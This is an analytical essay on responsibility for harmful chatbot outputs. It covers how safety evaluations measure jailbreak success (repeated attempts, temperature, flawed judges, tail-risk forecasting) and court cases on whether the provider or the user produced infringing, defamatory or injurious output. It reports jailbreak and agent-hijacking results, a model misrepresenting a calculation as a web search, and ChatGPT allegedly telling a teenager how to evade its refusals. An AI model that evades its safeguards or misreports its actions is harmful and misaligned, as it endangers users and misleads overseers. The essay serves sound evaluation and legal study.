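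When nobody knows the risks, outcomes also provide evidence about them. Suppose a provider's model is equally likely to be a risky one, expected to harm one user, or a safe one, expected to harm 0.01 users. If we learn that it has harmed someone, the odds are about 64 to 1 that it is the risky one. Much of the extra blame people place on whoever causes harm may reflect a reasonable guess that they were more careless. But that can't justify treating Ash and Birch differently, since their risks are known to be equal.

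The lorry driver's case is persuasive about what someone owes after an accident, but it doesn't show that he deserves more blame, because Williams assumed that he had done nothing wrong. Ash and Birch therefore seem equally blameworthy, although Ash has duties to the injured user that Birch doesn't.

This doesn't remove luck entirely, because chance in training also affects the risk, as Chang and colleagues found with small models. One of two equally careful developers may end up with a safer model by chance. But a developer can test a model before releasing it, so an unlucky training run is a weaker excuse than an unlucky draw in a single conversation.

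People don't normally choose a seed for the output it will produce. But someone running an open model could search for a seed that gives a harmful answer and publish it with the prompt. That person would be as responsible for the seed as for the prompt.

People choose how much randomness to allow and how many times to sample. In the customer-service example, whoever raises the temperature chooses to make a wrongful denial more likely. A harmful answer from Model A is a one in 10,000 accident for a user who sends the plain request once, but hardly an accident for a user who sends it 10,000 times, because that many attempts will probably produce at least one.

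The number of users matters in the same way. If Ash expands from a million conversations to ten million without making its model safer, the chance of seriously harming at least one user rises from 63% to 99.995%. Ash still can't know which user will be harmed, but it can no longer blame bad luck for the fact that someone was hurt.

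## What safety evaluations should report

The temperature and number of attempts chosen for a safety test can change the result as much as the choice of model does, but evaluators often publish attack success rates without stating them. One published rate may therefore be based on a single answer to each request and another on the worst of several hundred, though both are called attack success rates.

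### Rates that measure different things

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a comparison of this kind from a 2023 study of Llama 2 13B. The study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method, which varies the sampling settings, and 0.31 for a rival method, which adds a specially computed ending to the prompt. The two rates are not comparable because the first method got 392 attempts at each request, 8 under each of 49 combinations of settings, while the second got one. A program then picked the most harmful-looking of the 392 answers. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

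The rival method might still be worse. To find out, the researchers could have given it 392 attempts too.

Repeating a plain request can rival jailbreak methods. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, the best reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and most stayed below 60%. The 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, because the two studies used different judges and 2.0 is an unusually high temperature. Still, anyone who claims that clever wording defeats a model should show that it works better than sending the plain request the same number of times.

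Some of the 160 requests weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Yet the earlier comparison had reported success rates above 80% in that category as a sign of weak protection.

The number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewrites a request with one that wraps it in fiction. The rewriting attack had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%, when it could draw up to 25 answers per request and the fiction attack drew only one. When both could draw up to five, the rewriting attack had the lower rate, 16% to 66%. It also had fewer starting points in the second comparison, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

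### What temperature changes

The 2023 study concluded that some sampling settings make a model more vulnerable. To test this, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 answers to each request under each setting. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but raised the chance of success for others from practically zero to slightly above zero. Ten made-up requests show how this can happen.

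| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt, two easy requests | 100% | 80% |
| Chance per attempt, eight hard requests | 0% | 5% |
| Success rate with one attempt | 20% | 20% |
| Success rate with 49 attempts | 20% | 94% |

An operator whose customers ask each question once can ignore the change in temperature. A provider worried about persistent attackers can't.

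### Judges that favour one model

Suppose a fraction h of a model's answers are harmful. If a judge catches a share c of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, the tester will on average report

c × h + f × (1 − h)

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two equally safe systems and a judge that correctly assesses 80% of each system's answers. The middle rows of this table follow from their figures.

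| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are harmful | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful answers the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers it wrongly flags | 16% | 30% |
| Reported rate | 46% | 60% |

Real judges disagree by more than this. In one published test of a jailbreak, the choice of judge changed which model looked safer. The success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge based on ChatGPT.

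Rearranging the formula corrects the error:

h = (reported rate − f) ÷ (c − f)

This gives 50% for both systems, as it should. But c and f have to come from answers that people have labelled, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against labelling only one model's answers to save money and reusing the result for another. If the tester applied the first system's c and f to the second, its corrected rate would be 73%, and the gap between the two systems would grow from 14 points without correction to 23 with it. Fiedler found a real case on biology questions where a shared correction gave high confidence that the wrong model was more accurate.

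Fiedler recommends checking whether c − f is the same for both models before sharing a correction, but doesn't consider this sufficient. Both systems in the example pass this check, since c − f is 60% for each, so testers should also compare c and f separately. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds that, for any yes-or-no judge, the margin of error should reflect the sizes of both the labelled sample and the test.

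The judge's errors also vary with the attack. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into less common languages, a judge that only checked for refusal phrases put the success rate at 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks. A stricter judge put it at 2.7%, the lowest. In 31 of 50 answers that the researchers read, the model had only translated the request back into English.

Judge mistakes especially distort results for best-of-N attacks, because each repeated attempt gives the judge another chance to be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,642 human labels, includes one comparison where best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack but the lowest after correction. The four judges it audited did little better than chance. They would probably do much better on a full set of answers, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged,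 which left out the obvious refusals.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that false positives often affected results from repeated sampling less than results from single answers, because most of the successful requests had several harmful answers. One flagged answer out of 10,000 is much less convincing evidence of a success than 50, so testers should publish how many answers were flagged for each successful request.

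Judge error also limits how rare a behaviour an evaluation can measure. Suppose a provider wants to show that fewer than 0.1% of answers are harmful, using a judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. By the formula in *Noisy but Valid* (2026), the judge would flag 1.089% of answers from a model exactly at the limit and 1% from a model that was never harmful. Telling the two apart takes about 50,000 answers, and the provider would need to know the judge's 1% false-positive rate just as precisely.

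### Too few attempts

Many evaluations sample only one answer per request and so miss rare behaviour. Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026). The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer for four of these models.

| | One answer at temperature 0 | 10,000 answers at temperature 1 |
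|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The Llama model looked safer than the Qwen model at first, but less safe after 1,000 answers per request. The figures in the right-hand column are probably too high, because Angell and colleagues used the same program that *A Coin Flip for Safety* used to choose answers for labelling. People in that study found many of the program's flagged answers harmless, but Angell and colleagues set a stricter threshold for calling an answer harmful.

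Few testers can afford 10,000 answers per request, so Angell and colleagues use a shortcut called importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it refuses less often, draw answers from the copy, and weight each harmful answer by

probability under the original ÷ probability under the copy

If the modified copy writes an answer with probability 1 in 100 and the original model writes it with probability 1 in 100,000, each appearance counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. With this method, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so for a closed model, only the developer or someone the developer gives access to could use it.

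Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so measuring one prompt precisely isn't enough. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the temperature to 0 and varies only the prompt. Its method keeps the prompts that produce the most extreme answers, generates similar ones and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps one prompt in ten, the remaining prompts represent a one-in-a-thousand event. The method worked with as few as 200 evaluations, and the paper applies it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the paper studies excessively long and repetitive answers, not harmful ones. An artificial process also generates the prompts, so the probabilities are useful for comparing models but don't predict what real users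 will see.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues try to predict what will happen over many more prompts than a tester can try. They distinguish two risks. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts:

max(p₁, ..., pₙ)

The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when someone sends each prompt once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ)

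If 10,000 prompts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, the worst-query risk is only 0.01%, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

To forecast the worst-query risk, they measure the elicitation probability of, say, 1,000 prompts and turn each into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They keep the ten highest scores. For each one they note S, the share of prompts that score at least that high, which is 1/1,000 for the top prompt, 2/1,000 for the next and so on. They then fit a straight line:

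ln S = aψ + b

The worst of 100,000 prompts should be roughly a one-in-100,000 prompt, so they set S to 1/100,000, solve for ψ and convert ψ back to a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate hundred-year floods. The largest values in many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called the Gumbel distribution, in which ln S falls along a straight line when the scores are high.

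The line means that the exponent of the probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of prompts have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third. Two more tenfold increases give 10⁻²·⁶⁷ and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore work about once in 60 attempts, even though the top prompts in the test worked about once in 10,000.

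When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 prompts were typically off by a factor of about 20. These errors are large by most standards, but a tester who saw only refusals would otherwise have had no estimate.

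The method assumes that people will send the same kinds of prompts after release as the testers did, but attackers who learn from refusals won't. It also relies on just ten prompts, so an unlucky test set can skew its forecasts. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only on Claude models from 2024 and on deployments small enough to simulate.

### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators can get realistic prompts from real users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company removes the last answer from past ChatGPT conversations and has a new model write a replacement. The resulting predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour had a median error of a factor of 1.5.

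The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), reports more mixed results. For behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. Its worst error was on a behaviour in which the model used its browser as a calculator but presented this as a web search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

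Williams and colleagues then traced the source of the errors by having GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own release period. Any remaining difference from live results couldn't be due to the model or to a change in what users asked, so it had to come from the test environment, such as tools that behaved unrealistically. The environment was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A report on an AI agent should therefore describe its tools as carefully as its prompts.

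Replay can't find very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a billion users each send 20 messages a week, a one-in-a-million failure happens 20,000 times a week, even though it is five times rarer than that limit. Testers still need to search for such failures deliberately.

### What governments do and ask for

Government testers have begun to report the results of repeated attempts. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute described tests in which attackers tried to hijack an AI agent through text it read while working. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

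Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to test their most advanced models with at least as much skill at elicitation as the people likely to misuse them would have. They must also guard against models that deliberately underperform in tests. The code doesn't prescribe a number of attempts, so two companies could comply and publish success rates that aren't comparable.

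### A report on Models A and B

Publishing the elicitation probability for every test request would solve much of this problem. Readers could then calculate the success rate for any number of attempts, and so compare a study that made one attempt per request with a study that made 392. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues for also reporting how results vary across versions of an attack, because the most successful version fails on some requests where other versions succeed. Testers need to save every answer and its settings from the start, since Chouldechova and colleagues found that the usual records are too sparse to correct a bad comparison afterwards.

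A short report on one harmful answer might look like this for the hypothetical Models A and B. The tester used a temperature of 1 and the provider's normal hidden instructions, and people checked every answer the judge flagged. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| | Model A | Model B | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers in 3 million plain attempts | 300 (89–112 per million) | 3 (0.2–2.9 per million) | Which model to offer ordinary users |
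| Harmful answers in 10,000 pressured attempts | 2,000 (19–21%) | 20 (0.12–0.31%) | Whether to filter pressured requests |
| Chance of success within 25 pressured attempts | 99.6% | 5% | Whether to limit repeated attempts |
| Harmful answers per million requests, if 1% are pressured | 2,100 | 21 | Whether to release the model |
| Expert time spent finding the pressured request | 6 hours | None (copied from Model A) | How seriously to take skilled attackers |
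| Known harmful answers that the judge caught | 190 of 200 | 170 of 200 | Whether the comparison is fair |

Blocking users after 25 attempts would make Model B much safer but would barely help Model A. Readers couldn't see this difference from a single success rate. The human checks are essential for the top row because a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000 would flag about 3,000 of Model B's answers to the plain request, of which only three would be harmful.

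The judge also missed more of Model B's harmful answers. Correcting for this raises Model A's rates by about 5% and Model B's by about 18%. The correction hardly matters when the models differ by a factor of 100, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two models that were 10% apart.

The evidence is weakest on how well Model B resists attack. The expert spent six hours finding a prompt that works on Model A and none looking for one that works on Model B, so Model B's 0.2% may partly reflect a lack of effort. Before choosing Model B for its resistance to attack, a provider should pay for a six-hour search for a prompt that works on it.

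## Whether the provider or the user made the output, in copyright and defamation law

Testers measure how well a model resists attack by the hours it takes to find a working prompt. A provider being sued can cite the same kind of effort to argue that the person who prompted the output is responsible for it. This argument comes up in copyright cases, where a chatbot has reproduced protected text, and in defamation cases, where it has made a false statement that damages someone's reputation.

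### Simple prompts and provoked outputs

The clearest ruling on this question comes from Germany. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of nine songs and got them, sometimes exactly and sometimes with small changes. One typical prompt simply asked for the chorus of the hit "Atemlos" (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns and don't store songs, and that users are responsible for outputs because ChatGPT produces them only in response to prompts.

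The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025. It held that the model contained copies of the lyrics, because it could reproduce them, and that showing them to a user was a further act of copying. The court held OpenAI responsible for both because OpenAI had chosen the training data, was responsible for the model's design and ran the service, and because the model had generated the specific words. The court accepted that a provider can lose control of an output to a user who "provokes" it, but held that prompts as simple as GEMA's don't do that.

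The court also rejected OpenAI's objection based on sampling randomness, which was that ChatGPT only strings together likely words and so doesn't always answer a prompt in the same way. It ruled out coincidence because the songs were too long and complex. This reasoning is an informal substitute for a matched comparison. It is convincing for most of a song but would be weak for a single line, which a model might complete correctly without having learned it.

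If a user needed 5,000 attempts to get a lyric, a court might make only one of the two findings against the provider. It might treat the answer as the user's act, but the provider could still be liable for the copy inside the model, because the words would still have come from there. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

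A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*, about the image generator Stable Diffusion. It held that the model was not an infringing copy because it had never contained a copy of Getty's pictures. Taylor Wessing attributes the difference between the rulings to evidence, since Getty had neither alleged nor proved that the model had memorised any of its pictures.

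Getty dropped its copyright claim about outputs during the trial, so the court didn't decide who makes an infringing picture. A similar question arose under trade mark law, because some generated pictures carried imitations of Getty's watermarks. Stability blamed users, and complained that Getty had obtained examples with contrived prompts, such as Getty's own picture captions. The judge didn't accept that users were to blame, since Stability controlled the training, but she wanted evidence that real users in Britain would have seen the watermarks. She found only limited infringement.

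Contrived prompts can also help a provider. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, an American copyright case from June 2025, an expert used prompts designed to make Meta's Llama models repeat the plaintiffs' books. No model produced more than 50 words and punctuation marks, and the judge concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books. This result is good evidence about those books but weak evidence about others, since Cooper and colleagues found much of the first Harry Potter book in one Llama model.

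### When the chatbot looks the text up

Protected text can come from the prompt as well as the weights. Chatbots can search the web and add what they find to the prompt, so the prompt may contain an article that the user never typed or saw. *Like Company v Google*, the first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union, is about answers produced in this way.

Like Company runs Hungarian news sites, one of which reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later named the site and asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, which the article had not mentioned.

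The Hungarian court hearing the case sent four questions to the Court of Justice. The fourth is whether the provider reproduces an article when its chatbot displays some of the text in response to a user's prompt about the article. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, delivered his opinion, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026), on 3 November 2026.

In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if either reusing articles in this way is inherent in its business model or it hasn't taken credible and effective measures against such reuse. Neither condition depends on the user's wording, so a provider couldn't escape responsibility simply by showing that the user had asked for the article. This implies that a provider with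 effective safeguards might not be responsible when a user gets round them, unless the reuse is inherent in its business model.

Liability also requires an infringement. Szpunar advises that facts are free to reuse, but that an answer can infringe if the chatbot got past a barrier such as a paywall, or if it follows the article's expression of the facts so closely that the reader no longer needs the original. For the separate right to make an article available to the public, he looks at whether the article's expression is *systematically* recognisable in the chatbot's answers. That standard is closer to an elicitation probability than to a judgment of one output, so a single screenshot could hardly meet it.

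Rijo reports that Szpunar doubts whether the dolphin summary infringes at all. His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who are now deliberating.

### Volitional conduct

Under American law's volitional conduct requirement, a person directly infringes copyright only by doing something that counts as making the copy. Owning a machine that copies automatically may not be enough. The requirement dates to a 1995 case about Netcom, an internet provider whose system automatically stored infringing material. According to the National Law Review, courts have since looked for "some element of volition or causation", which doesn't require a conscious decision to copy.

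The 2008 appeal ruling in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* applied the rule to a television recorder that kept its recordings on the company's servers. The court held that the customer who told the system to record a programme made the copy. Spencer West's *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield* describes how the AI search company Perplexity has used that ruling against The New York Times. Perplexity argues that the user types a query, the system carries it out automatically, and nobody at the company decides to copy an article.

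Lawyers often compare such systems to photocopiers. A customer who uses a self-service machine makes the copy, but if a shop's staff copy books to order, the shop makes the copy. The comparison fits chatbots less well because a photocopier customer brings the book, while someone who asks a chatbot for a lyric usually doesn't have it. In Pager's view, the provider's volitional act comes much earlier, when it assembles a library of copyrighted works for training and makes the resulting system available to users.

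Perplexity's argument seems strongest when the user identifies the text, as a viewer does by choosing a programme. It is much weaker if someone asks for a poem about autumn and gets a copyrighted one. Neither the user nor anyone at the company chose that poem, and the random draw that led to it isn't a person's decision. That leaves the provider's choices about training data and filters to examine.

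A ruling that the user made the copy could largely end an American case against a provider. The copyright owner would then have to show that the provider contributed to the user's infringement. *Cox ruling in US clouds contributory infringement claims against AI companies* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reports that a Supreme Court decision in March 2026 has put such claims in doubt. Some Chinese courts consider direct and indirect liability together. According to *China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026), they look for fault or active involvement, and consider how much control the provider had over users' inputs and the output.

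### Tens of thousands of attempts

The best-known dispute about provoked outputs is *The New York Times v. OpenAI*. The newspaper sued in 2023, citing examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. The Verge's *OpenAI claims the Times cheated to get ChatGPT to regurgitate articles* reported that in February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss several of the claims and accused the Times of using "deceptive prompts". OpenAI's motion alleged that the Times had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products, and that producing the examples had taken tens of thousands of attempts.

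Even if that is true, so many attempts couldn't produce a long verbatim passage by luck. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested a Llama model on a novel it hadn't been trained on. With 50,000 attempts, it would have had only about a 1 in 200 billion chance of writing the most likely ordinary 50-token passage. If ChatGPT wrote long passages of Times articles that weren't in its prompt, it had almost certainly learned them in training. The number of attempts is relevant to how often ordinary users get such passages.

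The court has let much of the case continue. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein held that the examples and "widely publicized" infringement by users made it plausible that users were infringing copyright, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). On that theory, users are the direct infringers and OpenAI is liable for its part in their infringement, so the Supreme Court's decision raises doubts about the claim. In October 2025 Stein also allowed book authors to pursue claims about outputs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that he relied on just two outputs, both about novels by George R.R. Martin.

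Since then the argument has shifted from the newspaper's tests to records of real use. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs. That is 1.2 per million, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.8 if the logs are a random sample. At that rate, a billion chats would contain about 1,200 reproductions, so the figure can support both OpenAI's claim that they are rare and the newspaper's claim that they add up.

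The New York Times disputes OpenAI's interpretation of the logs. Its *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) asks the court to find that they show "substantial and systematic" regurgitation, or would have if OpenAI had produced them properly. A count of verbatim copies also leaves out close paraphrases and depends on which safeguards were running at the time. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against regurgitated text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Those logs are better evidence about the model than later ones, which tell us more about the product that people now use.

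OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* notes that the court dismissed further claims in August 2026. On 4 September, OpenAI, Microsoft and the news organisations each asked Stein to decide central questions, including fair use, without a trial. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that a trial is still possible.

### False statements about people

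In defamation cases, the user's efforts can also affect whether anyone believed the output. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit about firearms. After several failed attempts, he got a summary that falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

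The court gave three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he couldn't show any recoverable damages. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) emphasises the disclaimers and Riehl's admission that he hadn't believed the accusation.

None of these reasons makes Riehl the author of the false statement. His repeated attempts seem to have mattered because he saw several warnings about accuracy along the way. Someone who got the same accusation on the first attempt, with no warning, might well have believed it.

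In Germany, a similar argument about warnings failed. Google's AI Overview, the summary shown with its search results, had linked two publishers to frauds committed by unrelated companies with similar names. The Munich Regional Court held that these were Google's own statements, according to Enyo Law's *German Regional Court holds that Google is liable for answers* (2026). The web pages the summary drew on had made no such connection, and only Google had influence over the system. Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court rejected this, comparing it to a newspaper excusing a false front page by printing the correct version inside.

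The people who saw these statements had only typed a search, so Google had little basis for arguing that users had provoked the statements. London Freelance Branch's *Google is liable as publisher of 'AI' output* reports that the court's injunction of 28 May 2026 also requires Google to prevent comparable false claims in future, and that Google plans to appeal. Retraining alone may not be enough to comply, because a retrained model can still have a small chance of making the same mistake.

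In an American case, the activist Robby Starbuck complains of 22 statements that Google's AI generated about him between August and October 2025, including invented criminal convictions. He also relies on alleged outputs stating that the AI had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google argued that manipulative prompts had produced the output about bias.

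In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge refused on 24 July to dismiss the case. At this stage the court has to draw reasonable inferences in Starbuck's favour, so Judge Adams would not assume that anyone had manipulated the AI and left that question until both sides have exchanged evidence. She distinguished the Walters ruling partly because it came after such an exchange, and partly because Starbuck says he warned Google before the 22 statements appeared.

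The warnings look like much better evidence than the chatbot's admissions, because they bear on what Google knew regardless of the prompts. A chatbot that outputs made-up convictions can just as easily output a made-up count of its users. One way to test the admission of bias would be to send the same prompts with other names, both real and made-up. If the responses contain admissions of a plot against those people just as often, the prompt produced the admission about Starbuck.

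### Where the line might fall

In these copyright cases, and in Google's argument against Starbuck, a provider's responsibility depends partly on how much the user had to do to get the output. None of the courts has said how much the user must do before the provider is no longer responsible, whether measured in attempts, prompt length or probability. The Munich court held the provider responsible when a user asked for a song by name, but left "provoked" largely undefined. Szpunar's test doesn't set a numerical threshold either.

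"Provoking" could mean several things. The table shows four ways of getting the same song lyric from a chatbot, and the last column is a guess at how the Munich court's reasoning would apply to each.

| What the user does | Where the words come from | Who is responsible for the output |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the song by title, once | The model | Provider |
| Sends the same request 5,000 times | The model | Unclear |
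| Adds text designed to overcome a refusal | The model | Perhaps the user |
| Pastes in the lyric and asks for it back | The user | User |

The last row is the easiest case because the model contributed almost nothing. In the middle rows, the user was determined to get the lyric but supplied none of it, so it would be a mistake to attribute those outputs entirely to the user.

A limit on attempts would also depend partly on luck, since some users will by chance need far more attempts than others at the same request. A court that wanted a number would do better to ask for the request's elicitation probability and, separately, how much of the output was already in the prompt.

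Even then, a test based on effort would favour providers whose models refuse at first. Ahmed and colleagues needed repeated attempts to get Claude 3.7 Sonnet to continue the first Harry Potter book, while Gemini 2.5 Pro continued it without them. Claude's provider could therefore argue more convincingly that the researchers provoked the output, even though Claude reproduced more of the book. Rewarding refusals makes sense if the law is meant to encourage providers to build safeguards, which is the point of Szpunar's second condition. But he requires the safeguards to be effective, and one that fails after 258 automated attempts and then allows nearly the whole book to be reproduced would be hard to call effective.

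## Who pays when an output leads to injury

Copyright and defamation cases depend largely on who produced the words. When someone is injured or dies after using a chatbot, courts must also decide who should have prevented the harm, and they can split the cost among several parties. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers in the United States. Most plaintiffs argue that the provider was careless (negligence), that it supplied a defective product (product liability), or both.

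### How the law divides responsibility

A provider can be negligent only if it owed someone a duty of care, meaning a duty to take reasonable precautions against harming them. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of a reasonable precaution as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the injury it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million medical questions a year and one answer in a million causes an injury costing $500,000. The total loss is $50 million a year. If a second model that checks the answers would prevent half of the injuries, it would save $25 million. A provider that refused to spend $10 million on it would be careless, but one that refused to spend $40 million would not.

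Product liability depends on the product rather than the provider's conduct. In California, where many of the cases against OpenAI are, a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect in foreseeable use, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

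Manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse. A chair maker should expect people to stand on the seat, but not to use the chair as a raft. An intervening act, such as a crime by someone else, occurs between the defendant's conduct and the injury. It can end the defendant's liability if it was independent and unforeseeable. Courts have often treated suicide as an intervening act, with exceptions.

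Comparative fault reduces an injured person's damages by their share of the blame. If a jury finds the plaintiff 60% at fault for a $1 million loss, the plaintiff recovers $400,000 in California. In Florida, the plaintiff recovers nothing in most negligence cases, because state law bars claims by people who are more than 50% at fault. These percentages always add to 100%, unlike the excess fractions for a model and a prompt, because juries divide blame rather than measure causes.

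The table is a rough guide to how these rules might apply to three kinds of harmful output.

| | Jailbreak | Vulnerable user's long conversation | Rare bad answer to an ordinary question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | To expect attacks, though not to stop every one | Stronger once the user's messages reveal danger | To take reasonable care over common questions |
| Defective design | Safeguards are needlessly easy to beat | Features deepen dependence or weaken safeguards | A practical check would have caught the answer |
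| Foreseeable misuse | Usually the main dispute | Someone in distress may well evade safeguards | None |
| Intervening act | The attacker's crime | The suicide or violence | Usually none |
| Comparative fault | Reduces the attacker's own claim, not a victim's | May reduce the claim, but less for a child | Little, unless the user ignored a clear warning |

The effort needed to get a harmful output matters most in jailbreak cases. AISI's experts found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, so no provider can call jailbreaks unforeseeable. But a system that takes an expert hours to break is easier to defend as reasonably safe than one that takes minutes.

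### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Carrier Management, 2025).

OpenAI denies responsibility and, in its reply quoted by Futurism, blames Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The list covers several defences. Unforeseeable use can defeat a claim that the design was defective, while improper use may only reduce the damages.

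The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine deliberately got around its safety filters by disguising his intentions, and that ChatGPT pointed him to support more than 100 times. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* reports that the company also relies on its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

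The argument from the terms of use seems weak on foreseeability. A company forbids users to bypass its safeguards because it expects some to try. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT itself had given Adam the idea for how to get around its refusals. If so, OpenAI can hardly call the evasion unforeseeable. Breaching the terms could still count as fault on Adam's part, though courts generally expect less care from a child than from an adult.

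OpenAI can cite the 100 referrals as evidence that its safeguards often worked, but they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued. The family's complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

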